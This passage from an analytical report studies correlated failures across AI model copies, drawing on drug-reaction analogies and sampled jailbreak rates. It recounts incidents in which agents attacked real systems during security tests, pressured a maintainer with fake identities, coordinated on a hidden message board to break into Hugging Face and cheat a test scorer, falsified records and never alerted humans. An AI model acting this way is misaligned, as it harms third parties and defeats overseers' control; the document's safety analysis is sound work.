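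Zhou, Chen and colleagues also searched the FDA's database for reports that mentioned both heparin and dialysis. They found 817 from November 2007 through March 2008, or 163 a month, compared with 12.5 a month in the rest of 2000–2010. Many of the 817 may have had nothing to do with the contaminant, because fewer than half mentioned low blood pressure and news of a recall encourages doctors to report more. But the count also leaves out some reactions, because doctors never report all of them.

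These figures allow a rough estimate of q. If hospitals gave 2 million contaminated doses, the 785 serious reports amount to about 1 per 2,500 doses. If doctors reported only one serious reaction in ten, the true rate was about 1 in 250. Most patients who received contaminated heparin therefore had no obvious reaction.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues investigated C1 inhibitor, a blood protein that restrains kallikrein, as a possible reason. When they removed it from human plasma, the contaminant produced much more kallikrein activity. Putting enough of it back stopped the activity. The amount of working C1 inhibitor varies widely between people, and among patients with septic shock it ranged from under 20% to 300% of a reference level. Plasma with more of it generally showed less kallikrein activity, but the correlation was only about −0.41, so other differences between patients must also matter.

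The contaminant may also have varied. Vilanova and colleagues found that it made up about 5% of the heparin used at their hospital in Brazil, but none of the hospital's patients had a reaction. Laboratory tests showed that this contaminant could not activate the kallikrein pathway. The researchers suggest that it had lost some of its sulfate during transport or storage.

Reports of obvious reactions may still understate the harm. Kaiser and colleagues compared 220 adults who had heart surgery at a St. Louis hospital during the months of contamination with 918 similar patients who had surgery there in the same months of other years. At least one serious complication (a heart attack, stroke, pneumonia, kidney failure that required dialysis, or cardiac arrest) occurred in 20.9% of the potentially exposed patients and 12.0% of the others. Death rates were 5.9% and 3.5%, a difference that could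 easily be due to chance.

If the contaminant caused all the extra complications, it harmed about 1 in 11 of these patients, far more than the national reports suggest. This is possible because heart surgery requires very large doses of heparin, and a doctor treating pneumonia several days after an operation may not think to report the heparin. But the hospital did not record which lot each patient received, so nobody knows how many of the 220 were exposed. Most of the extra complications were cases of pneumonia, which an unusually bad winter for chest infections could also explain. The study covers one hospital and one winter, so it gives reason to suspect that q was higher in surgery than elsewhere, but it does not give a reliable value for q.

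Supporters of either view can use the heparin case. Although q was small, there was still a cluster because so many people received the drug. By the earlier formula for variance inflation, 785 serious reports correspond to nearly 800 times the variance expected if reactions were independent. Assuming independence would have been badly wrong, even though two particular patients on contaminated heparin were very unlikely both to react. If every exposed patient had reacted, though, hospitals would have faced millions of reactions instead of hundreds.

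### Six volunteers on one day

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody that no human had taken before. Within 90 minutes of a single dose, all six had a severe inflammatory reaction, and they later developed multiple organ failure. *New England journal report describes unique features of adverse reactions* (Mayor, 2006) summarises the account by the doctors who treated the men and compared their condition to septic shock.

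TGN1412 binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, which help direct immune attacks. T cells normally need two signals to become active, one from a fragment of a foreign protein and one through CD28. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that the antibody could activate them without the first signal. The activated cells released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins immune cells use to signal to each other, and the resulting inflammation damaged the men's organs.

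This reaction was much closer to type A than to type B, although it took everyone by surprise. All six men reacted, so it did not depend on an unusual feature of the patient, as an idiosyncratic reaction does. It also followed from what the drug was designed to do. According to *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody engineering, the developers chose TGN1412 because it could send a powerful signal to T cells.

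The developers didn't foresee the reaction because the animal tests misled them. CD28 is expressed differently in humans and in the monkeys they used. They set the first human dose at a fraction of the dose that appeared harmless in animals, but it was still dangerously high. According to *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, the monkeys released small amounts of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution.

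Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported that, even after the trial, scientists at a British government laboratory could not at first reproduce the reaction by adding the antibody to blood. *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007) describes how researchers later reproduced it by fixing the antibody in place before exposing human white blood cells to it. So the reaction was predictable in principle, but not with the usual tests.

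In this case e was 1, because all six men received the drug, and q was probably close to 1. Six reactions out of six do not prove that everyone would react, because there would still be a 5% chance of that result if q were 0.61. But even 0.61 is higher than the share of carriers with a confirmed reaction to abacavir, and no one selected these men for a risk allele.

Because researchers dosed them all on the same day, one pharmacological mistake caused six emergencies. An inquiry led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations on trial design in December 2006, and staggered dosing became a standard precaution in first human trials. Researchers give the drug to one volunteer, wait long enough for a serious reaction to appear, and only then give it to others. If q is close to 1 and the reaction takes 90 minutes, waiting one day would probably limit the harm to one person. Staged release of an AI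 model, in which a company gives it to a few users first, relies on the same idea.

Staggered dosing does little to protect patients from a reaction like the one to abacavir. The risk is 2.7% in unscreened patients, so researchers would need to treat about 37 of them on average to see one reaction. If they waited ten days after each patient, this would take about a year. Staggered dosing protects against dangers that appear quickly in most people, and type B reactions usually don't.

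### What survives of the contrast

Patients' drug reactions can also share a cause, so it is too simple to say that patients are independent and copies are not. Contaminated heparin produced hundreds of related reactions within a few months, and TGN1412 harmed everyone who took it. But these were not type B (idiosyncratic) reactions, because an impurity caused the heparin reactions and the drug's intended action caused the reactions to TGN1412. The two cases count against treating patients as independent in general, but they don't show that idiosyncratic reactions occur together.

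For true type B reactions, much of the contrast remains. Even when researchers have found a shared cause, it usually isn't enough to make a person ill. About half of carriers react to abacavir, but that is an extreme case. For most of the other combinations of drug and allele that they studied, Manson and colleagues used values below 1%. Whether a carrier reacts also depends on differences between patients, such as how well their immune systems hold back an attack. These differences keep q low and make it unlikely that one event will cause many patients to react at the same time.

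Patients also take a drug at different times, but this protection is less reliable because it depends on how people use the drug. Some medicines reach whole communities at once. Amodiaquine is one of the drugs that health workers give seasonally to prevent malaria, and Zhou, Park and colleagues report that up to 13.6% of people in some African countries have inherited two copies of gene variants that slow its breakdown and may raise the risk of side effects. If a campaign treated a whole district in one week, these people could fall ill in the same week. Their remaining protection would be the other differences between their bodies.

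## How often copies fail alike in the same context

Whatever makes one copy fail will make every copy fail only if q, the probability that a copy fails in a given context, is close to 1. Most carriers of a risk gene have a much lower probability of reacting to the drug. If q is 1 in 10,000, a thousand copies could read the same dangerous text and probably none would fail.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

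Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. Each model answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Each model also answered each request once by greedy decoding (temperature 0).

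| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Researchers testing Llama-3.1-8B found 5 dangerous requests when they drew one greedy answer per request, and about 230 when they drew 10,000 answers per request. The number kept rising as they drew more answers, which means many requests must have a small but nonzero chance of causing a failure. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and a thousand copies receive the request, about one will fail, and which one is random. These copies fail independently even though they have the same weights and have read the same text.

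Mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, it would flag 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly marked fewer than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. Its error rate may have been higher for the other models.

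### Why a failure may repeat even if q is usually small

Most failures could be repeatable even if q, the chance that a copy fails in a given context, is tiny in most contexts, because the few contexts with a high q produce a large share of the failures. For example, suppose 1,000 contexts each come up once, and q is 1 in 2,000 in 740 of them, 1 in 2 in five, and 0 in the rest. On average, the 740 produce 0.37 failures and the five produce 2.5, which is about 87% of the total.

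Now suppose one copy has failed and a second copy receives the same context. The chance that a copy fails in a randomly chosen context is the mean of q, and the chance that two copies both fail in it is the mean of q². The chance that the second fails, given that the first did, is therefore

mean of q² ÷ mean of q

In the example, this ratio is 44%, although the mean of q is only 0.29%. The ratio would equal q if q were the same in every context, and it would be 1 if q were always 0 or 1.

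The dispute is about this ratio. The shares in the table don't determine it, because they count a request with a q of 1 in 5,000 the same as one with a q of 1 in 2.

### Changes of wording

Angell and colleagues also tested whether q stays the same when a request is worded differently. This required estimating very small probabilities, so they used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity so that it refused less often, collected its answers, and corrected for the alteration. If the altered model was 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as 1/100 of a failure. With this method, 500 answers can be enough to estimate a q of around 1 in 10,000.

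They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings generally kept the meaning and were not designed to get past the model's refusals, but they often changed q by several orders of magnitude. These are the estimates for one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners:

| Model | q with the original wording | q with the most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
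| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The right-hand column gives the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would change q by less. The smallest estimates are also uncertain, because 10,000 answers are too few to check a probability of 1 in 8 million. But when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

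Copies with nearly identical contexts can behave differently. Suppose a dangerous message has 25 possible wordings, one with a q of 28% and the others with a q of almost 0. If 1,000 copies each receive a wording at random, about 40 receive the 28% wording and about 11 of them fail. If all 1,000 receive the same randomly chosen wording, usually none fail, but 1 time in 25 about 280 do. The average is about 11 failures in both cases, but the large cluster occurs only when every copy receives the same wording.

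Copies that read the same web page while doing different jobs share only part of their context, because the text around the page differs. Angell and colleagues reworded only the request, so their results don't show how much the surrounding text matters.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring token, so copies with identical contexts give nearly identical outputs. This pushes q towards 0 or 1. If a harmful answer depends on one token, greedy decoding never produces the answer when that token has a 5% chance at temperature 1, and always produces it when the token has a 60% chance.

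For Llama-3.1-8B, greedy decoding (temperature 0) would make nearly every copy fail on the same 5 requests and almost none fail on the other 308. At temperature 1, copies can fail on about 230 requests, but they fail only rarely on many of them. A company that sets the temperature to 0 may see failures in fewer contexts, but those failures will be more strongly correlated across copies.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that temperature 0 does not guarantee good behaviour. In a preliminary test of one small model, Google's Gemma 3N E4B, the average failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The main test gave four models, including Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5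 and 20 times at 0.8.

At temperature 0, Gemma failed in 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%. But Broadwater also counts gibberish as failure, along with answers that avoid a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. Only 5.4% of Gemma's answers and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's were harmful. Raising the temperature made little difference to three of the models, but it lowered the failure rate of GPT-OSS, whose failures at temperature 0 were mostly gibberish, from about 8% to about 3%.

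We can infer little about q in any one context from these averages. A harmful-answer rate of 5.4% could mean that about five of the 90 prompts fail every time or that all 90 fail about 5% of the time. Broadwater argues that failure is intermittent, because 100 tries per prompt revealed failures in many categories that had looked safe after three. But more tries should make an average more precise without shifting it, and Gemma's safety score was 0.978 out of 1 with three tries, compared with about 0.88 implied by its results over 100. Something else must have differed, perhaps the scoring. The study is good evidence that models fail at temperature 0, but weaker evidence that they do so only some of the time.

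### 122 runs of a security test

Companies increasingly use models as agents that work for hours. In a July 2026 test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave such agents similar tasks that involved breaking into a simulated computer network to find a protected piece of data. It gave them access to the real internet and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

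Nine of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners. This count comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused real harm.

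The 21% combines runs that started from different contexts, so it is not a value of q. AISI describes the runs as one challenge, but they used two simulated networks, and some of the instructions mistakenly put the route to the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions. That is closer to a per-context probability, but with only ten runs the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

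Some of the runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to connect their attack tools to the internet.

### Contexts in which most runs fail

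Experiments that recreate known failures give stronger evidence of high q. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of earlier incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. When Anthropic recreated the task as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

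Researchers can also restart a model from a fixed point in the record of an earlier run, as Anthropic did for the attack on the software project in AISI's test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

AISI ran similar experiments, giving Mythos 5 a standard summary of the run so far and letting it continue. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were particularly prominent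 in Mythos 5.

In some contexts, a recent frontier model fails on about four runs in five, well above the rate at which carriers react to abacavir. But researchers selected these contexts because a run had already gone wrong there, so we can't infer from them how common such contexts are.

Replaying a run from the middle also doesn't measure how likely a run is to reach that point. If 1 run in 20 reaches a point from which 83% of runs attack, the chance of that attack from the start is only about 4%. Few copies would share the same long history by accident, but many could if a company started them from one saved summary, as AISI did in its experiments.

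Some changes to the context had a large effect on q and others had almost none. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident with added technical details suggesting that the internet connection was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to say that it might be on the real internet, but about as likely to continue as before. When Anthropic added a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

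A reminder to stay within the task worked well only if it was recent. Anthropic inserted one at points close to harmful actions and counted how often Mythos 5 stopped:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

At these points, q was close to 1 without a reminder and about 0.1 with a recent one. Two copies at the same stage of the same task could have very different chances of failing because one had received a reminder a few turns later than the other.

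### How long runs drift apart

Two agents that start from the same context soon stop sharing it. One may open a different file first, and that file's contents then become part of its context. A website may also respond to one agent and time out for the other. If two runs have a 1% chance of diverging at each action, the chance that they still match is 37% after 100 actions and less than 1% after 500. The PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions. Greedy decoding would slow this divergence, but a small difference in a tool result would still be enough to start it.

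Drift can determine whether a run does harm. In another incident that Anthropic investigated, an internal research model broke into real systems, identified them as real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from around that point, the model continued its attack in most replays. Someone who saw only the original run could wrongly conclude that the model usually stops in this situation.

Early differences between copies can also grow, because a model's own actions become part of its context and make it more likely to continue the same way. Anthropic suspects that this is why reminders lose their effect so quickly. An agent that happens to start on a harmful plan may therefore become harder to stop as it continues, while another with the same instructions never starts on it.

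Runs that differ in detail can still end in the same kind of failure. If the permitted option is blocked, runs may reach the forbidden one in many different ways. The runs in Anthropic's simulation were free to diverge like this, yet 80% of them failed.

Drift spreads failures out over time. In the PyPI run, Mythos 5 committed to its plan at around action 67 but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so copies that started together could cause damage hours apart.

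### What is known of the distribution of q

The available evidence suggests that q varies enormously between contexts. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found four incidents of this severity, involving seven runs, or about 1 run in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated one of the tasks, Mythos 5 failed in about 80% of runs. Four of the seven runs were attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same test, and all four attacked the same company. This would be extremely unlikely if q were equally tiny in every context.

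The overall rate is low partly because most runs had no opportunity to do this kind of harm. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. Anthropic used Claude to review those and may have missed some incidents, since an earlier search of a smaller set had missed one of the four. But even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, it would be far below 80%.

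Anthropic also noticed that when it repeatedly asked Mythos 5, at the same point in a run, whether its actions might have real effects, the answers were highly correlated. At many of those points, then, the chance of a given answer must have been close to 0 or 1. This is evidence about what the model says rather than how often it does harm.

It is unclear how far the results from small models apply to frontier models. Frontier models also draw tokens at random, so they probably have many contexts with a small but non-zero q. The exact numbers are much less likely to carry over. Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B are about the same size, but one gave at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests and the other to 17.9%, so training can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before they reply, while the evidence from frontier models comes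 mainly from long security tasks.

Neither group of studies measured q across a representative sample of ordinary work. Angell and colleagues call this measurement a valuable next step. Without it, nobody can calculate the chance that a typical failure would repeat in a second copy.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the newer models' lower q, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test. If they were, their q could be higher in real use than in these experiments.

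## How many copies meet a trigger at once

Even if q is 1, copies fail together only if the exposure share, e, is large enough for many of them to meet the trigger at about the same time. A trigger in one customer's spreadsheet may reach only one copy, but a line in the instructions a company puts at the top of every session reaches every copy the company runs.

Almost any trigger will reach many copies if it lasts long enough, so e depends on the period considered. Suppose 1% of copies, chosen at random, read a dangerous web page each day. Then e is 1% after one day and 26% after 30 days. The relevant period runs from the first exposure until someone removes the trigger or stops the copies.

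Many copies can meet the same trigger in four main ways:

| Route | Example | What mainly sets e | Documented on a large scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central change | New weights or a new system prompt | How many copies get the change before someone reverses it | Yes |
| Outside event | A date, a news story, a poisoned web page or software package | How many copies' work brings it into their context | Not clearly |
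| Common task or scaffold | Thousands of agents take the same faulty test | How many copies have that task or scaffold | Yes, combined with messages |
| Messages between copies | One agent posts a plan and others read it | How many copies can reach the channel and run long enough to find it | Yes, combined with a common task |

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's own. A scaffold is the program that runs a model as an agent and gives the model its instructions and tools.

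### Changes made centrally

A company can change the behaviour of every copy within hours by updating the model's weights or system prompt. Unless it releases the change in stages, e is close to 1. New weights can change q in every context at once, much as contaminated heparin changed the risk for every patient who received it. They are not strictly a trigger, because they are not part of the context.

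The clearest AI case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). OpenAI began to release the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

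ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI did not say how many of them used the faulty version, but it was fully deployed for about three days, so the number was probably well over 100 million. OpenAI also did not publish a figure comparable to q. Many conversations offer no opportunity for flattery, and some users may have noticed no difference. The fault changed everyday behaviour, so the case shows how large e can become but is weak evidence about rare failures.

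Ordinary software provides a closer parallel to a rare failure. CrowdStrike sells security software for Windows computers and regularly sends it small files that describe new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a file that made computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

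CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mistake in a version of the software released in February. The new file required the software to check a 21st value when it had only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have read. Every computer with that version or a later one had contained the mistake for nearly five months. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because none required the 21st value. The weakness was therefore on all of these computers but harmless until one particular input arrived, as the argument about copies of an AI model predicts.

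A computer that met the conditions was very likely to crash, so the number of crashes depended mostly on e. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes. Some customers had kept the software a version or two behind as a precaution. This setting applied only to the software itself, so it did not reduce their exposure to the threat files, which went to everyone at once.

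The parallel with AI is limited because a program given the same file usually does the same thing. A trigger with a low q could reach 8.5 million copies of a model and make only a few of them fail.

### Events that enter many contexts

Some triggers could reach many copies without any action by the company that runs them. Companies often put the current date in the system prompt, so a model that misbehaved on a certain date could do so in nearly every session that day. A news story would reach fewer copies, mainly those that search for news or whose users bring it up. A poisoned web page or software package would reach only the copies whose tasks lead to it, so an attacker would prefer a popular package to an obscure page.

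In most of these events, the rest of each copy's context would differ, so even if many copies read the same passage, only a small fraction might fail.

The nearest documented case is an attack from August 2025, in which attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that many JavaScript developers use. Researchers at the security company Wiz reported that the malware looked for AI coding assistants on each victim's computer and instructed them to search for files worth stealing. One malicious package therefore gave similar instructions to many copies of several models. But the malware also stole credentials without the assistants' help, so the amount stolen is not a measure of how often the assistants obeyed.

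There seems to be no public case of a date or a news story making many copies fail at once, but nothing about how companies deploy models rules this out.

### Common tasks

Copies also share a trigger when someone gives them the same job. This happens most often in training and testing, where developers want many attempts at each task. If the instructions contain a mistake, every attempt starts with that mistake in its context.

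The shared feature can be a type of situation rather than a particular piece of text. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI describes two training tasks from that May. One involved a spreadsheet that depended on files behind blocked links, and the other required an unreachable protein database. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but neither agent could finish as instructed, and both turned to the same internal service to look for a way around this. A trigger as broad as "a task that cannot be done as instructed" can reach far more copies than any one sentence. It is also hard to eliminate, since OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure every problem has a proper solution.

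### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

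From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone. OpenAI wrote in a post about the incident that it intends to isolate agents in most training and evaluation settings and enables communication only in some. But these agents could all use an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found ways to leave each other messages there.

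Late on 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board by asking for help with a task it could not solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat the test's automated scorer. On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and others spread the news on the board. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack that day, mostly to look for information about the scorer.

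| Group | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Launched on the test | tens of thousands |
| Took part on the message board | about 1,200 |
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533, of whom over 90% joined the attack |
| Joined the attack in total | about 700 |

If the trigger was the message board, exposure was low. The exact number of agents launched is not public, but the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of 20,000 or 1.2% of 100,000, so e was probably between about 1% and 6%. Among the agents on the board, participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent confirmed that data could be extracted. Someone who sampled the launched agents at random would have found that only about 1–4% took part, and could easily have missed how similarly the exposed agents behaved.

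The 700 attackers were only 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board, but many of the others had probably stopped running before the attack began. Contaminated heparin produced a cluster of similar size in the opposite way, with many patients exposed and a low q.

The 90% figure comes from these 533 agents, which had already been on an unsanctioned board for hours, so it is not a value of q for an ordinary copy. Agents inclined to avoid such a place were less likely to be among them. Some of those that joined also took part only briefly before moving on.

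### What determined who was exposed

Impossible tasks were a major reason agents went to the board. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Some unsolved tasks may still be possible, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way.

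Most agents with an unsolved task still did not go to the board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 to 22,000 agents had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from this group, they were only about 5–27% of it.

OpenAI gave agents different reasoning allowances, and those with larger allowances were more likely to take part on the board because they had longer to search their surroundings. Exposure also rose when researchers launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, since these agents could find a board that was already busy.

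Exposure then fell abruptly. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at once. They included many of the attack's organisers, and all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think that some outside process probably ended the runs. If so, shared causes started the attack and another shared cause helped to end it.

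### Why so many agents joined

The near-uniform response has at least three possible explanations. Most of the agents had the same weights, many had the same kind of impossible task, and all of them could read messages that encouraged the attack. The incident does not show how much each contributed.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and later found that its training had sometimes rewarded it for using improvised channels to communicate. On 6 July, before the test restarted, OpenAI replaced the package service with a fresh one, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that started the main board a few hours later did not know that others had already begun. A tendency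 stored in the weights can explain why agents repeatedly began exchanging messages on their own, with no old messages to learn from, especially as OpenAI had trained the model while an earlier board was in use.

However, the agents also had a common reason to cooperate, because a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

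| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Persuasion may still have mattered even though only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment, because they could also learn from the board that an attack was under way and that others had joined it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent gave both the impossible task and the example of other agents as reasons, and its model had been trained to persist and collaborate.

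Agents with different weights took part in the same failure. The other 5% or so of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, though the test ran it with reduced safeguards. One of these copies ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others read data from private datasets.

GPT-5.6 Sol may have been less prone to join the attack than the internal model. A search for agents that had interacted with the main board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 (about 10% of the total) from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the 700 attackers, about 29% of its agents on the board joined, compared with about 62% for the internal model. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded, and the gap could have arisen because Sol's agents ran at different times or for shorter periods. It is unclear how many agents of each model OpenAI launched,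 so outsiders can't compare how often the two models found the board.

A few agents behaved differently. One decided to avoid the attack because it was malicious, and another continued but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. The real chance for each agent was evidently much lower, partly because some saw no easy way to report anything, and having many agents gives little protection if they all stay silent for the same reason.

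### How reliable the account is

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. They were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. The table of reasons deserves particular caution because the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully.

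The count of agents on the board is more reliable. The investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection of transcripts. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, but all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

Other gaps affect the explanation more than the count. OpenAI removed some figures from the published report, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had contact with the board, so they cannot show how similar agents behaved without that contact.

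### Contagion and shared weights

Contagion means that a failure in one copy raises the chance of failure in another. Copies that share weights can also fail alike even if they never communicate. Either effect can occur without the other. In AISI's test, four Mythos 5 runs independently found the same kind of route to the internet, which points to shared weights without contagion.

OpenAI's account contains an example of contagion between different models. On 19 July, agents running another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access to that service. This happened even though the model had gone through different training in its later stages and most of the original agents had stopped a week earlier.

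Contagion can also spread faster through a message board than between pairs of agents. In the fleet that Nagaraj and Lee modelled, a compromise passes along connections from one agent to the next. If the number of informed agents doubled each round, news that began with one agent would take nine rounds to reach 500. A post on a board can reach all 500 as soon as they next look. The post then acts much like an outside event, except that a copy created it.

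Shared weights may make contagion easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense without more context. They suggest the agents could fill in what was missing because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. For the same reason, a message that persuades one copy may be well suited to persuading the rest.

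Researchers could separate these causes by repeating the test with the channel blocked, with only solvable tasks, or with a different model reading the same messages, and counting how many agents still attacked. If blocking the channel prevented the cluster, contagion was necessary. If many isolated agents still attacked outside systems, the weights and the tasks would be enough to cause the attacks. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests because they had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and closed to research.

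OpenAI has tested one other shared cause, the instructions and scaffold. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the system prompt and scaffold from its public products. The agents in July had run with simpler, generic prompts. The experiments did not recreate the message board, so it is unknown whether agents with the public products' prompt would also have resisted hundreds of others urging them to join.

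## Whether different models fail independently

Differences between patients limit how many of them a single cause can harm. A company could seek similar protection by using several different models instead of thousands of copies of one, but this only works if the models fail on different inputs. Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software decades ago.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

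In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. The majority is rarely wrong if the versions fail independently.

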